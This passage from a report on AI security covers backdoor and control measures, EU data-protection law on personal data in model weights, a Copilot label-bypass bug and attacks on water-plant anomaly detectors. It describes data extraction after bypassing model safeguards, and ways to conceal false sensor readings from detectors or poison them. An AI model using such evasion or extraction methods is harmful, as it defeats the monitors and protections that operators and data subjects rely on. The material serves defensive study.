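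They also think criminals who want money are unlikely to bother with backdoors, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. That is plausible for the largest models, which are hard to poison reliably. A small fraud-scoring model is a much easier target, and a backdoor in it would directly make the attacker money.

The last approach, AI control, is designed for cases where the other three may have failed. Its methods include monitoring the model, limiting it to narrow tasks and isolating it from other systems. Banerjee and Aarne call it the least developed of the four, but simple versions are available to any company. The insurer could cap automatic payments and have an employee review a random 5% of low-scored claims. If an attacker sent 20 claims with the trigger phrase, the employee would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The employee would then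 have to recognise it as fraud without help from the score.

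## Personal data inside AI systems and the European regulators' opinion

Even if nobody has poisoned a model's training data or tampered with its weights, the model can do harm by reproducing personal data from the material its owner chose for training. The European Union's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information relating to an identifiable person but not anonymous information. If a trained model counts as anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself. Otherwise, a company that holds the weights has to protect them, and people in the training data may ask the company to erase data about them.

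National authorities had no common position on whether an AI model trained on personal data is anonymous, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, for an opinion. In December, the board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such models are not always anonymous and told authorities to judge each one separately.

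### Data in documents and data in weights

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example also builds an assistant to draft replies to claimants. It fine-tunes a language model on 50,000 old letters and uses retrieval-augmented generation to fetch passages from current claim files. The assistant now has personal data in two places, the fine-tuned model and the claim files.

The claim files are ordinary text, and the main danger is wrong permissions. If nobody restricts the software's search, an employee who handles car insurance could ask about back injuries and receive a stranger's medical report. The insurer can prevent this by having the software check the employee's permissions before it retrieves anything. That check would not stop theft by prompt injection, as EchoLeak demonstrated.

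A model trained on the same passage many times may learn to reproduce it word for word, even though its weights contain no text that anyone could look up. Researchers call this memorisation. The usual threat is extraction, in which someone gets the model to produce memorised text.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, which the EDPB cites, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT for about $200. Their prompts made the model depart from its usual chatbot behaviour, and they confirmed the passages by finding them in a large collection of web text. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

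In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the first Harry Potter book from four commercial models released in 2025. They recovered 95.8% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass any, and only 4% from GPT-4.1. These percentages are a poor guide to the risk for one person, because a famous book appears on the web many times, while a claimant's letter probably doesn't appear there at all. The insurer's risk depends more on its own fine-tuning, where the model may be trained on the same letters several times.

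Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who already has a letter measures how well the model predicts it, since models tend to predict text from their training data unusually well. If the insurer had trained the model only on letters about HIV treatment, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis.

The result is often uncertain, because a stock phrase is easy to predict even for a model that never saw the letter. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), whom the EDPB also cites, argue that such attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on someone's data. To know how often the method gives false alarms, the attacker would need an otherwise identical model trained without the letter, which outsiders don't have.

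### The security duties

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the insurer, even if a cloud company runs the software. Several of these duties concern security:

| Duty | What it means for the insurer's assistant |
|---|---|
| Integrity and confidentiality (Article 5) | Protect claim data against unauthorised use, loss and damage |
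| Protection by design and by default (Article 25) | Build in safeguards from the start, and by default use only the data each task needs |
| Security of processing (Article 32) | Choose measures that suit the risk, and regularly test whether they work |
| Notice of a breach (Articles 33 and 34) | Tell the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and tell the people affected if the risk is high |
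| Erasure (Article 17) | Delete a person's data on request in certain cases, such as when the insurer no longer needs it |

The GDPR's definition of a breach covers accidental loss and unauthorised changes as well as theft, so an intruder who altered the injury records that the assistant reads could cause one. If the breach happens at the cloud company, that company must tell the insurer without undue delay.

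For the document store, these duties are fairly easy to interpret. Whether they also cover the weights depends on the anonymity test.

### When a model counts as anonymous

Under the EDPB's test, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant. So must the likelihood that someone could obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions.

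Authorities have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They also have to consider people who were never supposed to have the model. The insurer might run the assistant behind a filter that removes names from its answers, but an employee who copied the weights could run the model without the filter. The filter therefore helps only with the second part of the test.

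The likelihood has to be insignificant for every person in the data. Suppose an attack on the insurer's model reliably recovers details about five of 50,000 claimants. The model fails the test, even though the average likelihood across all claimants is only 0.01%.

Some models fail by design. The EDPB's examples are a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice and a model meant to answer questions with personal data from its training. For other models, the board lists evidence that an authority might examine:

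- how the developer chose its sources and filtered out unnecessary personal data
- whether it used privacy-preserving training methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the effect of any one person's data
- reports from code reviews and audits
- who tested the model against extraction, membership inference and similar attacks, when and how they did it, and what they found
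- the amount of training data compared with the number of weights

None of these methods is conclusive, and the EDPB accepts others that protect people equally well. It warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. An internal model may need less testing than one released to the public, because fewer people can try to attack it. A company whose records do not support its claim that a model is anonymous may have broken the GDPR's accountability rule, even if the model reveals no personal data.

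The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026), which replace guidance from 2014, add a way to test whether an inference about someone relies on that person's data. A company can produce its supposedly anonymous data twice, once with the person's record and once without it. The inference relies on that person's data if it works only with the record, and comes from general patterns if it works both times.

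The insurer could do the same with its model. Suppose it predicts that a certain roofer has a bad back. If a second model, trained without that roofer's letters, makes the same prediction, the first may have learned only that roofers often hurt their backs. If only the first model gives the right hospital, it has probably memorised a letter. Training a second model for each of 50,000 claimants would be impractical, so the insurer would have to test a sample, perhaps starting with the most unusual letters.

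### What has changed since the Opinion

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. An EU agency had collected comments from people affected by a bank's failure and passed them to a consultant without the names. The court accepted that the same information can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and anonymous for one that cannot. But it held that the agency should have told the commenters that the consultant would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the agency when it collected them.

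This could help a company that receives a model and cannot realistically extract personal data from it. The help is limited because the EDPB warns in its draft that data remains personal if the recipient is likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people. The board also gives little weight to contractual promises not to attempt identification. They can supplement technical protection but not replace it, partly because the parties may later change or ignore them.

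Anonymous data can also become personal data as attacks improve or more information becomes available. Model weights that a company treated as anonymous in 2024 may become personal data in 2027 because of a new extraction method. If the company relied on keeping other information secret to preserve anonymity, and an intruder steals that information, the company may have to report a breach of data it had considered outside data protection law. The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

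On the same day as that draft, the EDPB published its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also for consultation. They recommend excluding unneeded personal data before and after collection. They also recommend using reliable sources, recording when each item was collected, and validating data before training. These three steps are meant to keep personal data accurate, but they would also make some poisoning attacks harder.

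The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, announced that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents could read. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR. Friends and colleagues of an agent's user may not know that the agent reads their messages. The companies' commitments should keep those messages out of the models' weights, but an agent with access to a mailbox can still retrieve them.

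The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that it expects to save businesses money (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Among other changes, the Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only when the risk to people is high.

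National governments agreed on their own position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) describes as coming at the expense of privacy. The campaign group noyb calls the changes "massive loopholes for AI" in *AI* (2026), but Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, says they maintain high standards of privacy, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

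The governments' agreement is a negotiating position, and they still have to settle the final text with the European Parliament. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. The 72-hour deadline remains in force until a new law takes effect.

### Confidential emails that Copilot should have skipped

A data protection control can fail without an attacker. In January 2026, customers noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising emails marked confidential, even though their administrators had configured it not to.

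Organisations can put a sensitivity label on an email or document and set a policy that keeps Copilot from using anything with that label. When the policy works, Copilot may report that it has found a relevant email but can't disclose the contents. An error in Microsoft's code caused Copilot to ignore the policy for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not seem to be affected.

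Customers reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft's notice is dated 3 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). A fix was reaching customers by 10 February, and Microsoft expected to finish the rollout by 24 February. Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations the fault affected, but it classed the fault as an "advisory", which usually means limited impact, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails*.

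ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* quotes Microsoft's defence that nobody gained access to information they were not already allowed to see. The emails were the user's own. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but irrelevant, because the organisations had decided that the AI should not process those emails for any user.

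If Copilot showed a summary only to the person who wrote the email, the risk to others may have been too low to require a report under the GDPR. But a manager's draft about an employee's illness is personal data about the employee, and the safeguard the employer had chosen for it did not work. The manager might also have pasted the summary into a document for the whole team without realising that it came from a confidential email.

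Copilot treated the organisation's own material as permitted, without any hostile input, because the software did not apply the label in two folders. Customers could have found the fault with a simple test, by putting a labelled email with an invented project name in every folder, asking the assistant about each project, and repeating this after every update. Office365ITPros ran a similar test with a fictitious "Project Bunny", but only after the fix, and found that the policy worked. Customers could not have repaired the fault themselves, except perhaps by switching Copilot off.

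### One request for erasure

Suppose a claimant whose case closed years ago asks the insurer to erase everything about a back injury, and the insurer has no legal reason to keep it. An employee deletes the file from the document store, along with the passages and embeddings that the software made from it. The employee then searches for the claimant's name to confirm that the assistant can no longer find the file. Backups may keep a copy until the insurer overwrites them, but most of the work takes less than an hour.

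The model was also fine-tuned on the claimant's letters. Deleting them from the training folder does not change the weights, where their influence is mixed with that of 50,000 other letters. Unless the insurer can show that the model is anonymous, it has three main options.

Retraining is the most thorough method. The insurer removes the claimant's letters, goes back to the original model and repeats the fine-tuning. The new model learns nothing from the removed letters, although other people's letters may still mention the claimant. For a small model this may take one night, and the insurer could handle a month's requests together. If the claimant had also written about the injury on a public blog, the developer of the original model would need weeks or months of computing to retrain it, which the insurer cannot do itself.

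Unlearning costs less than retraining. It adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as though it had never seen the chosen text, usually by training it to avoid that text while preserving its other abilities. This may only hide the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to keep a model useful. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models by rounding each weight to a four-bit value, the figure rose to 83%, because unlearning had changed many weights so slightly that rounding undid the changes. An insurer that compressed its model to save money could therefore restore information from the claimant's letters without knowing it.

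The quickest option is an output filter that blocks any answer containing the claimant's name. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could still describe the injury without the name. The insurer also has to store the name to block it, even though the claimant asked for erasure.

The EDPB mentions filters and unlearning as possible safeguards but does not treat either as equivalent to deletion. It suggests letting people report memorised text and explain how to reproduce it, so that the developer can test a remedy. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase part or all of the dataset, or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate. A company that uses someone else's model should therefore check how the developer obtained the data and whether an authority or court has found a violation.

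Keeping the claimant's data out of the weights would have been easier. Before fine-tuning, the insurer could have replaced names and addresses with invented ones, as the EDPB suggests, because the assistant only needs to learn how the insurer writes letters. Facts about individuals would have stayed in the document store, where employees can delete them. Replacing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, because a letter about a rare accident might still identify the claimant.

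### Logs that investigators need and claimants want erased

The claimant's data may also be in a third place, the assistant's logs. To investigate an attack like EchoLeak, the insurer needs to know what an employee asked, which documents the software fetched and what the assistant answered. A log of this contains personal data about claimants and records what each employee did at work. It is also an attractive target for attackers because it collects sensitive passages from many files.

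The 72-hour deadline is a reason to keep detailed logs, because without them the insurer may be unable to work out whose data leaked. But the GDPR also forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than they need it. If the insurer deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers an attack after 90, it will have little evidence to investigate. Keeping all the logs for two years would help investigators, but it would also preserve a record of the back injury long after the insurer had erased the claim file.

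The conflict between security and deleting personal data is greatest for logs that nobody can edit, such as those the NSA recommends for provenance records. Such a log prevents intruders from removing the traces of an attack, but it also prevents employees from deleting a claimant's data.

One compromise is to split the log. The permanent part records the time, the employee's account code and the document's number, while the full text goes into an encrypted store for perhaps 90 days. After an erasure, the document number no longer refers to any stored document. Investigators could still see that someone had retrieved 4,000 files in one night, but after 90 days they could no longer read the hostile email that caused it. The account codes remain personal data as long as the insurer can match them to employees, so the insurer also needs to limit access to the permanent part.

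### How far the law demands technical security

The GDPR is a partial counterexample to the common complaint that AI governance produces documents instead of protection, because it makes security of processing a legal duty. A company that fails in this duty can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is twice that for violating the basic principles, including integrity and confidentiality, or people's rights, including erasure.

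Under the regulators' guidance, whether data is legally anonymous also depends on technical facts. In one example from the EDPB's anonymisation draft, a media company wants to share data that is anonymous unless someone combines it with information on its servers. The company's network security is out of date and intruders have broken in before, so it cannot treat the data as anonymous for those intruders. It decides to upgrade its security and test again. A policy forbidding people to identify anyone would not have been enough.

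The counterargument is that companies cannot tell in advance what will satisfy the law. The GDPR requires "appropriate" measures, and the anonymity test depends on whether a likelihood is "insignificant" and which means are "reasonably likely" to be used. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for any of these terms, so two insurers with identical models and test results could get different answers from the authorities in Dublin and Paris. *Unboxing the EDPB opinion on AI models* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, warns of such fragmentation and notes that the Opinion leaves some of the most pressing questions open.

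The same lawyers think the board would have been unwise to give firm answers while the technology was changing so quickly. A 2023 rule requiring resistance to known attacks would have missed those discovered the following year. Vague standards can also lead companies to do more than a fixed minimum, though a company may equally conclude that no amount of testing will be enough and spend the money on lawyers instead.

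The objection is much stronger for weights than for documents. An authority does not need a numerical limit to conclude that a car insurance clerk should not see a stranger's medical report, or that an insurer should test whether its confidentiality labels work. For weights, both the law and the science are unsettled, because nobody can test a model against every possible extraction method. A company that wants a predictable answer can avoid much of the problem by training on as little personal data as possible. EDPB (2025), a set of webinar slides by the board's secretariat, confirms that the GDPR does not apply to an anonymised model, but notes that "the bar is high" for a model to qualify.

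## A water plant's attack detector and false sensor readings

A water plant's operators need to know when someone has falsified a sensor reading, such as the water level in a tank. For about a decade, researchers have trained models to detect such attacks. A model learns what a plant's sensor readings look like in normal operation, and software raises an alarm when new readings depart from that pattern. This approach, called anomaly detection, suits plants because they produce plenty of normal data and very few examples of attacks.

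The detector does not control any equipment, so fooling it gives an attacker no extra control over pumps and valves. However, operators lose a warning and may not notice the damage until water has spilled onto the floor.

### The Singapore testbed and two related datasets

Few plant owners share recordings of their operations, so much of this research relies on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, including chemical dosing, filtration and reverse osmosis. Each stage has its own PLC. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes 11 days of continuous operation, starting in December 2015. The researchers recorded 51 sensors, pumps and valves once a second, which gave 946,722 sets of readings. They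 ran the plant normally for seven days and attacked it during the other four.

In one attack, the attackers switched off a pump that empties a tank and sent a false, constant level reading of 700 mm for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle after the attack. In another, they sent a false reading of 1,100 mm for a different tank. The PLC responded to the apparent surplus by pumping water out, and the real level fell below its low mark. Given more time, the attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

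Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, but *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a page from iTrust, the university centre that runs the testbed, lists 41. Later papers repeat both figures. iTrust also built a water distribution testbed called WADI and, according to its *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, later removed readings from periods when that plant was unstable. A third dataset, BATADAL, comes from a competition held in 2016 and 2017 and contains data from a computer simulation of a water distribution network.

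| Dataset | Type of system | Normal operation | Attacks | Signals recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Working treatment plant | 7 days | 36 or 41 | 51 |
| WADI | Working distribution network | 14 days | 15 | 123 |
| BATADAL | Simulated distribution network | 365 days | 14 | 43 |

### From a reading to an alarm

Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that turns a set of readings into an internal code and then rebuilds the readings from it. Developers train it only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal combinations accurately and unusual ones badly. Other detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones. In both designs, software compares the model's estimates with the actual readings and calculates an error. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*,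 studied a detector that uses this formula:

ε = (d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n

Here n is the number of signals, and each d is the difference between one reading and the model's estimate of it. The detector raises an alarm when ε exceeds a threshold, θ, which its designers set so that 99.5% of the errors in the normal training data fell below it. The detector averages ε over a short period, 60 seconds in the WADI tests, to keep brief glitches from causing alarms.

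A hypothetical tank has three sensors, which measure inflow, water level and outflow. Each reading is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the detector's threshold is 0.005.

| | Inflow | Level | Outflow | Error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal readings | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | |
| Model's estimates | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Readings with a false level | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| Model's estimates | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0135 |

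In the normal case, the squared differences are 0.0004, 0.0001 and 0.0001, and their average is far below the threshold. The false level produces a squared difference of 0.04, which raises the average to 0.0135 and sets off the alarm. The false reading is also one of the model's inputs, so it pulls the estimated level down from about 0.60 to 0.50 and makes the error smaller than the amount by which the reading was falsified.

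### Hiding an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues considered an attacker who has already disturbed the plant and wants to hide the disturbance. This attacker can access the plant's network and change readings as they travel from the PLCs to the supervisory computer, which passes them to the detector. That is a lot of access, but once an attacker has it, the readings may be easy to change because many old devices cannot authenticate their messages.

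The researchers compared three ways to hide an attack from the detector. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded on a normal day. An attacker who knows the detector and its threshold can find the signal with the largest error, replace it with another value from its normal range, and repeat this until the detector would not raise an alarm. An attacker who doesn't know the particular detector can record normal traffic and train a separate autoencoder on it to turn abnormal readings into ones that look normal. These altered readings are adversarial examples that consist of sensor values instead of pixels.

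The percentages below are recall, the share of moments during attacks that the detector flagged.

| Signals the attacker can change | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | Knowledge of the detector | 14% | 7% |
| All | Attacker's own autoencoder | 14% | 31% |
| Those from one PLC | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those from one PLC | Knowledge of the detector | 34% | 12% |
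| Those from one PLC | Attacker's own autoencoder | 34% | 36% |

An attacker who knew the detector could cut its recall on WADI from 68% to 12% by changing four of 82 signals. Replaying earlier readings for only some sensors was much less reliable. In one set of BATADAL tests, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 signals caused more alarms than not concealing the attack, because the earlier readings from some sensors did not match the current readings from the others.

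The team also tested its methods on the working WADI testbed, simulating an attacker who could change every signal. The detector caught four of five disturbances when the attacker did not conceal them, but none when the attacker did. The attacker's autoencoder took about five milliseconds to process each set of readings, far less than the ten seconds between sets.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

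Detectors drift like other models, so owners may retrain them regularly on recent data. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) examines how an attacker could exploit this retraining. The attacker needs to control only one sensor, for example by replacing it or sending false data down its cable, and both the PLC and the detector receive the false value. The researchers assumed that the attacker also knows the model and its retraining schedule, which is realistic mainly for a well-resourced group.

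The detector retrains only on readings that caused no alarm, so the attacker has to falsify the readings gradually. The sensor first reports values that are slightly wrong. After retraining, the detector treats them as normal, and the attacker can make the next values less accurate. Eventually the detector accepts a reading that would have set off an alarm at the start.

The researchers tried this with seven SWaT attacks that used false tank levels. The dataset does not contain the true levels during those attacks, so they recreated the attacks using recordings of normal operation. They reported whether poisoning succeeded rather than detection rates. Poisoning succeeded if the detector missed the planned attack and raised no false alarms on normal data.

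A simple method moved the readings in steps from normal values towards the planned attack. It hid all seven attacks from a detector that examined two moments at a time, and six of the seven when the detector examined 10, 20 or 30. A more mathematical method, which calculated how each false reading would change the model, did no better on SWaT, where it hid between four and six attacks.

Many of the poisoning runs needed more false data than the original training set contained. Injecting that much data gives operators time to notice the attack, and ordinary changes in the plant may undo the attacker's work. An earlier study, *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), concluded that detectors of this type resist poisoning better than models that classify images or malware.

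Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences: a lower threshold, longer sequences of readings, and two detectors that examine sequences of different lengths. Longer sequences reduced accuracy only slightly. In tests on artificial signals, one planned attack required eight poisoned samples against a short-sequence detector and five against a long-sequence one, but 62 against both together. A plant could also keep recordings of simulated attacks and test every retrained model on them before using it. A model that had stopped detecting a false tank level would fail this test if the recordings included a similar attack.

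### How physical laws limit a false reading

Water has to come from somewhere, which makes some lies hard to sustain. The level in a straight-sided tank obeys a simple equation:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, with 20 litres a minute flowing in and 8 flowing out. The net 12 litres a minute raises the level by 6 mm a minute. If an attacker reports a constant level, after ten minutes it will be 60 mm below the level calculated from the flow meters. The attacker can lower the reported inflow to 8 litres a minute, but then it will not match the reading from a meter at the pump that feeds the tank.

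An attacker who controls one PLC may be able to change all the signals that pass through it at once. A second sensor is therefore a more useful check when it has its own cable and controller. Two identical level sensors side by side mainly protect against breakdowns because, as Kravchik and colleagues point out, redundant sensors often share a location, a supplier and the same protection. A float switch wired directly to a pump's power supply would be harder to manipulate over the network, and it could stop an overflow even if every screen showed a normal level.

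A learned detector only approximates these physical relationships, so an attacker can sometimes find a false combination of readings that it accepts. Engineers can also write the relationships down as rules. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) describes rule-based detectors that researchers ran on SWaT while teams of hackers attacked it. The researchers saw no false alarms in normal operation but warned that incomplete or badly tuned rules could cause them.

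*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) argues for monitoring network traffic as well as physical readings, because some attacks show up only in the readings and others only in the traffic. The attacker Erba and colleagues describe, for example, makes the readings look normal but still has to intercept and alter messages.

### What happened to newer detectors in 2026

Researchers have since developed more elaborate detectors, some of which learn how sensors affect one another. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the saved errors of five detectors on SWaT, WADI and another industrial dataset, HAI. For each detector, they set a threshold that its errors exceeded on 1% of normal training readings. On SWaT, four detectors' errors exceeded their thresholds on 78% to 80% of later normal readings. Drift on that scale would have given an operator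 almost continuous alarms.

The exception was GeCo, which derives explicit formulas from normal operation and had a rate of 1.3%. It did worse on WADI, where it only weakly separated attacks from normal readings.

Updating the detectors' model of normal operation with recent data helped in some cases but not all. Shi and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a random moment during an attack has a larger error than a random normal one, where guessing gives 0.5. An update raised one detector's AUC on WADI from 0.45 to about 0.79, but updating GeCo on SWaT lowered its AUC from 0.89 to about 0.52.

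SWaT contains about ten hours of continuous attack data, and some updates added it to the record of normal behaviour. A long attack can therefore poison a detector even if the attacker didn't intend to. Pausing updates while many alarms were active prevented this for some detectors but not others. Updating only when errors had stayed high for most of the recording gave the best average score, 0.81, compared with about 0.75 for never updating and 0.76 for always updating. However, the researchers used the whole recording to make that choice, which a plant cannot do.

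Small amounts of contaminated training data can also do great harm. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on SWaT data in which they had marked some attack readings as normal. A labelling mistake or a compromised historian could cause the same contamination. They scored the detectors using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

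An autoencoder that works on sequences had the best score on clean data, 0.88. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the training data cut its score to 0.44. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even when the added readings equaled 10% of the training data. PCA also trained in under two seconds, while the autoencoder took more than two minutes.

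The contamination made attacks look ordinary to the detector but did not plant a hidden behaviour, as poisoned web text can in a language model. Ozbek and colleagues chose the contaminating readings at random or by a simple measure of similarity. An attacker who designed them for a particular detector might do more damage, and earlier researchers had poisoned PCA detectors in other fields. Even with these simple methods, a plant that chose a detector by its score on clean data would have picked one of the fragile ones.

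### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that checks the plant once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces about 86 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, investigating them would take an operator more than seven hours a day. Over a year, the operator would see about 31,500 false alarms and perhaps one real attack.

Alarms in consecutive seconds often come from the same disturbance, so software can combine them into fewer interruptions. Checking less often also reduces false alarms. At the same rate per decision, a detector that decides every 30 seconds raises about three a day. The delay hardly matters for a tank that takes an hour to overflow, but it could matter for equipment that fails in seconds. In Erba and colleagues' live test on WADI, the detector raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal running, equivalent to about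 seven a day.

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. In interviews for *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024), three participants said that false alarms had led them to ignore emails from a commercial monitoring tool. If nobody reads a detector's alarms, an attack can go unnoticed even when the detector flags it.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but can also let false sensor readings go undetected. Suppose that in the tank example, 0.1% of normal readings exceed the threshold of 0.005, and that raising it to 0.015 cuts false alarms from 86 a day to nine. The false level in the example produced an error of 0.0135, so it would not cause an alarm at the higher threshold.

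The formula also gives the largest error in a false level reading that can escape detection. If the other two readings match the model's estimates exactly, the false level can differ from its estimate by up to √(3θ). On a level scale of one metre, this is about 12 cm at the lower threshold and 21 cm at the higher one. A higher threshold also makes poisoning faster. In an idealised case where each retraining fits the model fully to the latest false readings, an attacker needs five rounds to shift the reported level by 60 cm at the lower threshold and three at the higher one.

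On SWaT, Kravchik and colleagues could hide one gradual attack with only one or two poisoned samples when the detector's threshold was 0.2. When they halved the threshold to 0.1, poisoning failed against every detector that examined ten or more moments at a time. They could have lowered it to 0.05 without causing false alarms on SWaT. A plant whose readings drift as much as Shi and colleagues found may not be able to set the threshold that low without false alarms.

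In some designs, people correct the detector. With *DAICS* (2020), a technician marks an alarm as false, and the software adjusts the model so that similar readings do not cause another. This can quickly reduce the workload after a change of equipment, but marking a real attack as a false alarm would train the detector to accept it.

*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports interviews with 19 people, including engineers at water and steel plants, and finds that staff respond very differently to faults and attacks. Most detectors cannot distinguish between the two. Calling a repair crew wastes time if an intruder is changing the readings, and shutting down a unit over a worn-out sensor can be expensive.

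In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify alarms as attacks, physical faults, unusual but normal operation, or bad sensors. Their software first compared related measurements, such as a pump's reported status and the flow through it. A fast model called Jev then estimated the cause in about one second, compared with tens of seconds for a large language model. When Jev and a set of handwritten rules agreed that an alarm was harmless, the system skipped the large language model.

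This avoided 35% to 38% of the slower reviews in the final tests on the main network, without reducing overall accuracy. Jev's own accuracy was modest, with an average F1 score of 0.62 to 0.64 across the four causes on familiar types of event. Attacks concealed by false readings still needed the slower review. All the tests used simulated water networks, so a real control room might avoid fewer reviews.

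### Whether testbed scores predict performance in a plant

SWaT is a real plant with working pumps, so it gives better evidence than a simulation. But seven days of normal running cannot include a change of season, a year of wear or much maintenance. A full-size plant also has different tanks and limits. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) notes that developers have to train a detector separately for each site, and that detectors have performed worse in trial deployments than in artificial tests.

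A common scoring practice called point adjustment can make detectors look better than they are. A detector that flags one second of a ten-minute attack gets credit for all 600. That may be reasonable if one alarm is enough to alert an operator, but it also rewards detectors that raise alarms at random. *PhaseNet++* (2026) describes a newer SWaT detector, evaluates it without point adjustment, and sets its threshold from normal data alone.

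*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compares 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Neither is a water plant, but both depend on flows, pressures, temperatures and valves. Blakely added the same types of disturbance to recordings from each and allowed every detector a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

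| Disturbance | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant | Older statistical, simulator | Older statistical, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with gaps | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Unstable control loop | 90% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| False oscillation in flow | 34% | 1% | 100% | 6% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detectors did much worse on the real plant for the first three disturbances, while the older methods mostly kept their scores. Detectors that ranked high on one system tended to rank high on the other, so a simulator may help a plant choose which ones to try, but the plant could not have used it to predict how many attacks they would catch. No detector caught replay on either system, perhaps because the processes were so steady that old readings looked like current ones.

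A detector that flags 10% of altered readings may still catch the attack, since one alarm can be enough. Blakely also compared two different processes, so the gap may come from differences in equipment rather than from simulation. The disturbances were changes to saved recordings and, unlike Erba and colleagues' attacks, did not adapt to the detector. An attacker who adapted would probably evade it more often.

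The sodium facility ran steadily for almost all of the recording, with no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that neural detectors might perform better in a plant that often changes its operating mode, because simple statistical models assume that normal conditions stay much the same. Testing several detectors first would cost an operator less than buying one on the strength of its SWaT score. Running them for a few months without connecting them to the control room's alarms would show how often each raises false alarms during maintenance, startups and changes in demand. Adding simulated attacks to a copy of the data recorded during that trial would give a rough idea of which attacks each detector misses.

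## The nine-agency guidance on AI in industrial control systems

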